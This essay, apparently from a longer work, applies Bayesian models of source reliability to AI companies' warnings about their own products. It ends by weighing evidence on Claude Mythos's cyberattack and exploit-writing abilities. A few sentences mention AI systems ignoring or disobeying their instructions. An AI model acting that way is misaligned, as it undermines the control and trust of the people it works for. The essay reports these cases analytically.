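If readers find a claim unlikely enough, better evidence for it can make them more suspicious. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook on probability. Researchers had reported that Gloria Stewart could identify cards by telepathy. Guessing with a one in five chance of success would have given her about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 attempts, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410 right, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

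If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations for Mrs Stewart's reported results, the probability of telepathy, written as a decimal, would begin with more than a hundred nines. Jaynes still didn't believe in it, because he had seen only a report of the experiment, and such a report could have come about in other ways. Somebody may have kept poor records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She may have cheated with a small mirror, or the researchers may have invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and considered each more likely than telepathy.

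Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion. Suppose he had put deception at one in a thousand, and thought it as likely as telepathy to produce such a score. The score rules out luck but leaves deception ten million times more likely than telepathy, as it was before. Deception rises from one in a thousand to almost certain, while telepathy becomes a thousand times more likely but only reaches one in ten million. A score just above 7,420 would not have made anyone suspect a trick. Jaynes concluded that the more sensational the data, the more strongly they lead such a reader to believe in error or deception, and that believers in telepathy will never persuade scientists until they find a way to rule these out.

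Jaynes didn't think this made doubters right. Educated people in the 18th century dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore, and changed their minds only after meteorites fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803 and left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but at first they didn't believe this one. He won them over by giving away the software so they could try it on their own data without trusting him, which is an example of screening off.

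An AI company that announces an enormous advance is in the same position. A capability skeptic who suspects a rigged test may be reasoning as Jaynes did about Mrs Stewart, or may be like the people who laughed at meteorites, and the size of the claim is not enough to tell which.

### Sources that are worse than useless

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source can at worst be useless. The philosopher Erik Olsson developed an alternative in which a source can be reliably wrong. The reader assigns a probability to every possible rate of accuracy, from always right to always wrong. If the average rate, weighted by these probabilities, is *m*, the likelihood ratio of a report is m/(1 − m). Someone who thinks a company is right only 40% of the time has a ratio of 2/3. If they initially put the probability of danger at 5%, a warning from the company lowers it to about 3.4%. People who say that a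 danger must be fake because a particular company is warning about it are treating the company as wrong more often than right.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared the two models by simulating readers who received ten reports from one source. The readers initially expected the source to be right two-thirds of the time, and adjusted their trust after each report according to how well it fitted their current beliefs. Other simulated readers kept their trust fixed at two-thirds.

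Adjusting trust hardly helped. When readers began with no information about whether the claim was true, those using either model were about as accurate as those with fixed trust, and they could not detect a source that always lied. Olsson's model allows for liars, but a reader who starts out slightly trusting will believe a liar's first report, and each later report will then seem to confirm it. Readers using Olsson's model did better against liars if they knew in advance how often claims of that kind were true. But if such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, these readers relied so heavily on this knowledge that they virtually ignored the reports.

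These readers were judging the source by whether it agreed with them. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with judging a source by outcomes, as researchers do when they compare pregnancy test results with who turned out to be pregnant. Outcomes are sometimes available for AI too. Sean Heelan could check Anthropic's 2024 example of a security flaw, and Mozilla could count the problems it fixed with Mythos's help. These checks are better guides to Anthropic's reliability on this subject than how plausible its announcements sounded.

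### Do people reason this way?

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary people adjust their beliefs and their trust together. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing a claim was, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then imagined hearing it from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.8 points in the first version of the experiment and 2.2 in the second. Unreliable sources lowered them by 0.7 and 1.7 points.

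Collins and colleagues take these falls as evidence for Olsson's model, since a useless source should have left the ratings unchanged. But people first rated each claim without being told who had made it, and some may have imagined an ordinary, fairly sensible speaker. Learning that the speaker was Michael the drug addict would then have removed a little of the support they had assumed, lowering the rating even if they thought his opinion was useless rather than misleading.

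Other participants rated the source instead of the claim. When Michael said something they expected, such as that people with a cough should have plenty to drink, their trust in him rose by about half a point in both versions. When he recommended Valium, it fell by 1.1 points in one version, but the result in the other was inconclusive. In a final experiment, with 416 people, nobody mentioned reliability. Participants heard a source make one claim and then rated a second, unrelated one, for instance about a new heart drug. They rated the second claim 0.6 points less convincing when the first had been surprising rather than expected.

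People seem to judge sources by what they say, as both models assume, and they do it without prompting. The surprising claims weren't known to be false, and participants had rated them an average of 3.0 and 4.3 out of 10 beforehand. In a public dispute, someone can therefore lose trust in the whole other side without catching it in a mistake. If boosters and the alarmed camp each hear mostly surprising things from the other, each will trust the other less over time, even without the kind of motivated reasoning that experiments try to detect.

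### Counting the same doubt twice

Under the model, much distrust is reasonable, but not all of it. The trusting reader, for example, ended up thinking that danger was 50% likely and that the company was 47% likely to be reliable. She might now think, "I only half trust this company, so its warning can't be worth much," and recalculate the ratio with *r* at 47% instead of 90%. The ratio would fall from 19 to 2.8, and her estimate of the chance of danger would fall to 13%.

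This is a mistake, though it feels like caution, because it counts her 5% prior twice. Her trust in the company fell only because she had thought danger unlikely, and she then started from the same prior when she weighed the marked-down report. Her lower opinion of the company is a result of the calculation, so she can't feed it back in as if it were independent evidence.

The same applies to the quality of a study. It can be reasonable to suspect that an experiment was probably flawed because its result is so unlikely. But it isn't reasonable to then ignore the result on the grounds that the experiment was flawed, unless the reader has found a flaw that doesn't depend on the result being unlikely.

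Scientists do grade studies by their conclusions. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes an experiment that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993. He sent questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 people from organisations sceptical of the paranormal, asking each to assess an invented telepathy experiment. About a third replied. Koehler varied whether the result was positive or negative and whether the methods were good, such as how the experimenters kept the sender and receiver apart. Both groups gave higher marks to studies that agreed with them. The tendency was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

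The doubters may have been no less rational than the believers. If telepathy is even roughly as unlikely as Jaynes thought, a positive result is a good reason to suspect an unreported flaw. A believer has less reason to suspect a negative result, because telepathy could be real and still not show up in a given experiment. The doubters would have been wrong only if they then counted their low marks as further evidence against telepathy, and we can't tell from the marks whether they did. Koehler also sent some parapsychologists a version without results. A mark given without seeing the results can't depend on the conclusion, so a reader can safely use it to decide how much weight the conclusion deserves.

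### Kelly on dogmatism

Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the death penalty experiment, did not think their students were wrong to rate studies that agreed with their views more highly. They wrote that people with a well-founded belief may reasonably give more credence to studies that support it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly replied in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that doing so is a mild form of dogmatism.

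Kelly takes from Saul Kripke a puzzle in which a full dogmatist argues, "My belief is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading, so I should ignore it." The argument fails because the new evidence may mean that he is no longer entitled to the belief he is using to dismiss it. It also has the absurd consequence that if he consults two equally reliable experts who disagree, he'll side with whichever he visited first. Kelly thinks evidence should count the same in whatever order it arrives, and objects that people who merely discount unwelcome evidence break this rule too.

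The effect can be large in this model. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and hears from two sources, each as good as the trusting reader's company. One reports danger and the other reports safety, so the reports should cancel out and leave her at 50%. If she counts her prior twice, the first report moves her to 95% or 5%, and she then trusts the second source less because it contradicts the first. She ends at 87% if she heard the warning first and at 13% if she heard the reassurance first.

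But Kelly's objection doesn't rule out every use of prior beliefs to judge a source. Merdes and colleagues point out that if readers remember every report and always calculate from their starting points, the order of the reports makes no difference, even though their opinion of each source depends on how plausible its report was. In practice, hardly anyone can remember every report they have heard about AI, so people carry forward only their latest opinion and level of trust, and the order starts to matter.

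Kelly is more lenient towards people who look harder at evidence they dislike. Suppose Socrates argues that the soul is immortal, and his friend Cebes is sure that it isn't. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But he might be so sure there is a flaw that he searches until he finds one, and that flaw would be just as real if a believer in immortality had found it. Likewise, Marcus's point that the testers had switched off sandboxing when they tested Mythos would be just as good if an admirer of Anthropic had made it.

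Kelly's position on uneven scrutiny is more guarded than *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) suggests. The paper takes him to be committed to the view that uneven scrutiny is rational. But he treats how long to spend on an argument as a practical question, and the answer may depend on whether you have a plane to catch. He also thinks that people who know about this habit should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, because they will have collected more objections to the other side than to their own. For example, if a capability skeptic has found real flaws in six impressive results but never looked for any in the unimpressive ones, the six objections are valid but form a biased sample.

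Kelly's view has the awkward consequence that someone who has never heard of the habit may reasonably stay more confident than someone who has. He accepts this, comparing it to believing a friend who, unknown to you, passes on only the bad news about someone. He admits the case is less clear when the filtering happens in your own mind.

Growing disagreement between camps therefore doesn't prove that either is irrational. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* goes further and argues that clear violations of Bayes' rule are rare, and that most experiments said to show them have produced results that are not obviously inconsistent with the rule. But this claim is about the average person in a study, and someone who can be seen counting the same doubt twice is still making a mistake.

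### One report heard three times

Reports that share an origin are easy to overcount. Suppose three news stories warn about a new AI system, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. If the three reporters investigated separately, the ratios multiply to 64, and a reader who started at 5% should go to 77%. If they all rewrote the same press release, the stories count as one report, and the reader should go only to 17%. Rebuttals work the same way, so fifty posts repeating one critic's complaint should count as one.

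Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested whether people allow for this. They asked 100 people how likely it was that the UK stock market would crash within six months. The average answer was 29%, and it rose to 65% after three economists each said they were completely certain of a crash. The first economist's prediction lowered people's trust in her, but the other two economists' predictions restored it.

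Participants then considered what they would think if all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. Their belief in a crash fell from 65% to 32% if the school had a bad reputation, and to 55% if it had a good one. Most of the fall to 32% probably came from learning that the economists were badly trained, so the fall to 55% is a better measure of how much people cared about the shared background. It suggests that people allow for a shared background when somebody points it out, though newspaper readers usually have to find out about it for themselves.

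Both camps in the AI debate have reason to check whether their sources reached their views independently. Several researchers who warn of catastrophe may have absorbed the same arguments while working at the same company, and several skeptics may be relying on the same critical blog post. Such agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

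### Distrust that nothing could reduce

If *r* is exactly zero, every report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and trust never rises above zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), Jaynes thought it "too dogmatic" to give even perfect extrasensory perception a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change one's mind.

Few people would admit to a zero, but they can reach the same position by explaining away whatever a source says. When an AI company says its system is dangerous, the critic replies that fear sells. When it says the system is safe, the critic replies that reassurance sells. Each reply is plausible by itself, but together they are inconsistent, because dismissing both statements means treating the company as almost certain to say each of two opposite things. If an unreliable company would warn 90% of the time regardless of the truth, it would reassure people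 only 10% of the time. A reassurance is then quite strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of more than 5 in favour of safety, and it should lower the wary reader's belief in danger from 5% to 1%.

The critic could answer that companies issue warnings before a launch and reassurances after it. That answer is consistent, but it is also a prediction, so a company doing the reverse should count against the critic.

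### Doctors and drug companies

Even someone who avoids these errors can discount a source too much or too little. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomised experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They sent American physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in whether they named the funder as a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody. Of the 503 physicians they approached, 269 responded. These physicians could tell good methods from bad, and preferred drugs that had been through better trials. But the odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were only about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the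 NIH had. They also rated the same methods as less rigorous when the summary named a company as the funder than when it named no funder.

A Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh, updated in 2017, gives a reason to be wary of company-sponsored medical research. Cochrane is a network of researchers who pool the results of medical studies. The review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Yet sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

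Under some simple assumptions, that would justify halving the likelihood ratio of a reported success. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and that independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all independent trials then succeed, and a success is four times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Company trials would succeed 27% more often, or 63.5% of the time. If all the extra successes are really failures, companies must be presenting about 27% of their failures as successes. They would then report success for 85% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't, which is a ratio of about 2.

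On those assumptions, a positive result from a company trial deserves about half the weight of one from an independent trial. If companies succeed more often because they choose more promising drugs to test, the ratio stays at 4 and their reports deserve no discount. The physicians' discount therefore looks defensible, though perhaps too large. The comparison is rough, because willingness to prescribe is not the same as belief. But even a ratio of 2 doubles the odds that a drug works, so these figures don't justify ignoring company trials.

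The physicians discounted company trials by about as much when the methods were good as when they were poor. That looks like a mistake, because strict methods should leave a company fewer ways to get the result it wants. The Cochrane findings partly justify it, though. If the usual quality checks don't explain why sponsored studies get such favourable results, then passing those checks isn't a reason to drop the discount. Marking down the methods because of the funder is harder to defend, since a physician who also discounted the result for its funding would be counting the same doubt twice.

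### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies and their critics. A commentator who would call nine out of ten new models overblown, regardless of what the models can do, has an *a* of 90% for that verdict, so the verdict deserves as little weight as a warning from a company that always warns. If the same commentator admits to being impressed, that should count for a lot.

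The size of the discount doesn't carry over to AI. The Cochrane reviewers could compare sponsored studies with a large number of independent ones, but readers of AI announcements have nothing similar. They have to guess at *r* and *a*, often from how plausible the announcements seem, a method that worked poorly in the simulations. Drug companies also have an obvious interest in one kind of result, while an AI company might gain from seeming to have a powerful product or a safe one. A track record in AI also goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic's record on security flaws did between Opus and Mythos.

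The model also treats reliability as a single quality, but it is at least two. Madsen and colleagues distinguish expertise, the ability to give accurate information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. A carpenter may know all about wood and still exaggerate the quality of the planks he wants to sell. Marcus relied on this distinction when he accepted only part of what Jacob Coxon said. Someone who says only that they "don't trust" an AI company hasn't said whether they expect it to lie or to be mistaken, and answering each doubt would take different evidence.

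Readers who want to examine their own distrust of a source can ask three questions:

1. **How often would this source say this if it were false?** An actual number is best, even a rough one, because "they would say that" could mean 20% or 95%. It helps to put the same question to a source on one's own side.
2. **Did the doubt come before the conclusion or after it?** A doubt based on the source's record or the study's methods can lower the weight of the evidence. If the doubt arose only because the conclusion seemed unlikely, the reader's prior already includes it.
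3. **What could this source publish that would change my mind?** If the answer is nothing, the distrust no longer depends on anything the source does.

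## Are AI companies' warnings about their own products advertising?

AI companies often warn that their own products are dangerous. Many people give these warnings no weight at all, and their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. A product can be very dangerous only if it is very powerful.
2. Power sells.
3. Companies say whatever sells.
4. So an AI company would call its product dangerous whether or not it was.
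5. So the warning is no evidence of danger.

Step 5 follows from step 4, since such a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1, but this doesn't show that the product is harmless.

### Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Critics who make this argument disagree about what the companies hope to gain. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks they want investment, because a technology that could end humanity seems to deserve a huge share of society's money. He calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists who believed companies' exaggerated claims and turned the promises into threats. Seymour applies the term to people inside the companies.

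Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a milder version of the argument. He writes that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely answer work emails, so the warnings help to sell it even if the people giving them don't intend that. He allows that the risks may also be real. Brennan (2026), *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, features a less forgiving critic.

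Other critics think the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about current problems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become preoccupied with AI. The critics in the article want more attention paid to discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

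David Sacks, the White House adviser, sees the warnings as an attempt at regulatory capture rather than as advertising. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to get rules that would suit it at the expense of start-ups.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory, which implies that reading about extinction should make people care less about present harms. Their experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments couldn't show whether the warnings take up legislators' time or space in newspapers.

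Experts can hold both worries too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. They expected only five to stay above 10% with practical safeguards in place. These included dangerous capabilities, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss of $100 billion was enough.

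The capture theory predicts that a company will support rules that hurt its smaller rivals. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California bill, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a bill seems poorly suited to shutting out start-ups. Sacks could reply that one law makes the next easier to pass, and that rich companies cope better with any rules. But if he would call it capture whether Anthropic backed a bill that spared start-ups or one that burdened them, neither choice is evidence for his theory.

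### Does danger sell?

The hype theory depends on the claim that danger implies power. This is true of hacking, because a program that can break into a bank must have some capability. It is less true of other dangers. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous because it is incompetent, and a system that ignores its instructions should put off anyone who wants to use it, even for routine tasks like answering emails.

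Even when danger implies power, it may not attract customers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, points out that airlines stopped mentioning safety in their advertisements because it reminded people of crashes. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they were already avoiding pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. After a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, the whole industry stopped using the word "safe".

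The comparison has limits, because people may well think an AI system is cleverer if it might take over, whereas nobody thinks a plane is faster because it might crash. Gioino also thinks Anthropic's warnings have impressed some audiences, including investors and corporate buyers. But the corporate buyers she describes believe Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. They are paying for safety, which a company can advertise only to customers who already believe in the danger.

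Anthropic has used fear in its marketing. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition cameras and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought it was satire. Somebody at Anthropic must have expected the theme to help the company, but the advertisement doesn't show whether it did.

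The general public seems unimpressed. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which over three-quarters of Americans said they trusted it only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that warnings caused these attitudes, and blames the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it promised. The polls don't show whether he is right. They also don't show that distrust reduced anyone's sales, since people's use of AI kept rising.

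If warnings sold products, more AI companies would probably issue them. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, calls talk of human extinction nonsense, and Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Their companies need customers and investors as much as Anthropic does, so commercial pressure alone doesn't determine what an AI company says about danger. Its leaders' beliefs and the kind of customer it hopes to attract probably matter too.

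That makes it hard to argue that a company would issue the same warning whatever the facts were. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that the company would warn 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a warning raises the reader's estimate to 27%. Now suppose the company has invited outsiders to test the system. A false warning would soon embarrass it, so it would warn only 15% of the time if the system was safe. The ratio is then 6, and a warning raises the estimate to 60%. A specific claim about what a model can do this month is easier to test than a claim about extinction in ten years, so it deserves more weight.

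### Offers from opponents and confessions

People tend to think less of a proposal when an opponent makes it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco area about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers credited the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80% when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

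Some of that drop may have been sensible, because Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that hurt his own country. Ross and Stillinger found a clearer case at Stanford, where students wanted the university to stop investing in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two possible compromises and told some students that the university was about to adopt one. Students tended to think less of whichever plan they were told it would adopt. The university was involved either way, so the students weren't just reacting to an unfamiliar or hostile source. They may still have inferred that the plan on offer was the one that required the least of the university.

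Similarly, a critic might spend years demanding that AI companies admit their products are dangerous, then call the admission a sales pitch. To find out how much of this is reactive devaluation, researchers could show different groups the same warning, credited to Anthropic, a university or a government laboratory. As with Gorbachev, they would then have to work out how much of the difference in the groups' reactions was reasonable.

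People also tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had schoolchildren read an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as a public prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones.

American courts rely on the same idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but can make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and said something so damaging to himself that a reasonable person would have said it only if it was true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that this exception covers only the damaging parts. If a man confesses to carrying drugs and adds that they belonged to someone else, the confession damages him, but the addition may help him.

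A company's warning also mixes self-promotion with admissions of defects, and it helps to treat these separately. When Anthropic says that Mythos is far better than earlier models at breaking into software, it is praising its product, and readers can discount that as they would any other praise. A company that says only careful companies should build such systems is recommending itself. But when a company reports that its model disobeyed instructions, it is admitting to a defect.

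Some of what Anthropic said about Mythos was bad advertising. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's work on testing models for dangers, said that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models, and that other companies could release equally capable ones without safeguards. Those statements make Mythos seem less unique, though a company might still make them to lobby for stricter rules on its competitors.

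### Did they mean it?

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the warnings are not a corporate plot. He said that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

There is strong evidence that Amodei worried about AI's risks early on. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, so a marketing strategy invented in the 2020s can't explain what he said then. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed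 an alliance of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

Many of the critics accept this. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon's warning, sincerely believe what they say. But sincere people can be wrong, and Amodei might have held the same belief for thirteen years without good evidence. His sincerity could also help the advertising, because investors are more likely to believe someone who means it. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished between two reasons for doubting a speaker: reporting bias, where he won't say what he thinks, and knowledge bias, where his background has given him a distorted picture. Alexander's history of Amodei helps to rule out reporting bias but provides little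 evidence about knowledge bias.

His evidence about outside researchers comes mostly from surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project on the future of AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey he cites. The results were similar in the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

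Alarmed researchers may have been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 15% of the people they contacted took part. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for everyone else. The medians for academics and for people working in industry were both at least 5%.

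This makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the result. But it also means that some of the 5% estimates came from people who could hardly remember thinking about the question. These respondents probably weren't serving a company's interests, but they weren't giving an expert opinion on extinction either.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and got a very different impression. In mid-2024, they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype. Another 4% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. More common answers included malicious use, misinformation and the effect on jobs. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

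The two surveys are compatible. A person can think there is a 5% chance of a plane crash and still, perhaps unwisely, worry most about missing the connection. Alexander's figures show that many researchers think a catastrophe is possible, and O'Donovan and colleagues show that few are preoccupied with it. So it goes too far to say that outsiders are "just as concerned" as a chief executive who writes long essays about the danger.

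The two groups of researchers have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts undermined its results by asking for probabilities of extinction, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts says that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited began the survey but the final analysis included 4.3%.

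The experts Alexander names also have more ties to AI companies and to each other than his argument suggests. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years before he left in 2023 to warn about AI. In 2017, Paul Christiano and Amodei were the only two people on OpenAI's safety team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, also worked at OpenAI, and Coxon worked at Anthropic, Amodei's company. The 2013 conversation that shows Amodei's sincerity also shows that he was talking to Yudkowsky's circle before he led a company. These people may have persuaded each other with good arguments, but they aren't independent sources.

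Field found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes his results as showing that disagreement about the risk depends partly on people's exposure to those ideas. The alarmed camp can take this to mean that people worry once they understand the arguments. Danger skeptics can reply that the people who read about AI safety are the ones who were already worried. Researchers can't determine which is right from a survey taken at one time, but they could teach randomly chosen experts the arguments on both sides and see whether their estimates of the risk changed.

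### What a warning costs

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so economists look for *costly signals*, which are actions that only a sincere person would find worthwhile. Suppose that being thought responsible is worth $10 million to any AI company, and that delaying a product costs $15 million. A company that cares only about money won't delay, because it would lose $5 million overall. A company that fears an accident might also value the extra safety at $8 million, so it would gain $3 million overall by delaying. Outsiders can then tell the two kinds of company apart by whether they delay. If delaying costs only $6 million, both will delay and outsiders will learn nothing.

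Some individuals have risked or given up large sums of money. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. The simplest explanation is that they believed what they were saying, although they may also have gained attention or respect.

How much Anthropic has given up is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably kill everyone, so this low estimate came from someone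 who takes the danger seriously.

That figure measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much it costs Anthropic, so critics could not use it alone to show that the delay is only a gesture. Six weeks could be expensive for a company in a race and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for responsibility may have been worth a great deal to it. Without knowing what the delay costs and what that reputation was worth, nobody can say whether an insincere company would have done the same. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's resignation.

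### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI held back a model before Anthropic did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise, though it was looking for investors and got $1 billion from Microsoft in July 2019. The warning may have been sincere even if it was excessive. Alexander describes Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's research, as anxious "to the point of paranoia" in those years about releasing its work.

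Seven years later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and this time outsiders could test the claims within weeks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic gave roughly 50 companies access in April 2026, and some critics dismissed the restriction as a PR move. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, including on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts.

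In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and reached a mixed conclusion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Anthropic had claimed a large improvement in two skills that an attacker needs: finding weaknesses in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use a known weakness to break in.

Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some skeptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that this could have been an honest mistake, because some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and other tests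 had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models to support the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Curl's maintainers ran one of the hardest trials, on widely used software they had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

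The security company XBOW called Mythos "a major advance". In its tests, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

| Claim about Mythos | Who made it | How it stood by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a leap forward in writing exploits | Anthropic | Well supported |
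| It is a leap forward in finding flaws | Anthropic | Unclear, because spending rose at the same time |
| It is only incrementally better than earlier models | Marcus | Wrong about exploits, possibly right about finding flaws |
| Models that anyone can download can do some of the same work | Marcus | Partly supported: small models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised |
| It is no better than GPT-5.5 | Some skeptics | Nearly right about an early version, wrong about the one Anthropic's partners received |

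Marcus's complaint that Anthropic had tested Mythos with defences switched off is also still partly valid. Two of the tests that contributed most to Epoch AI's result used real weaknesses, one with standard protections on and the other with them off. AISI's results don't yet show how Mythos would do against a network with active defences, but it is building harder simulations that include them.

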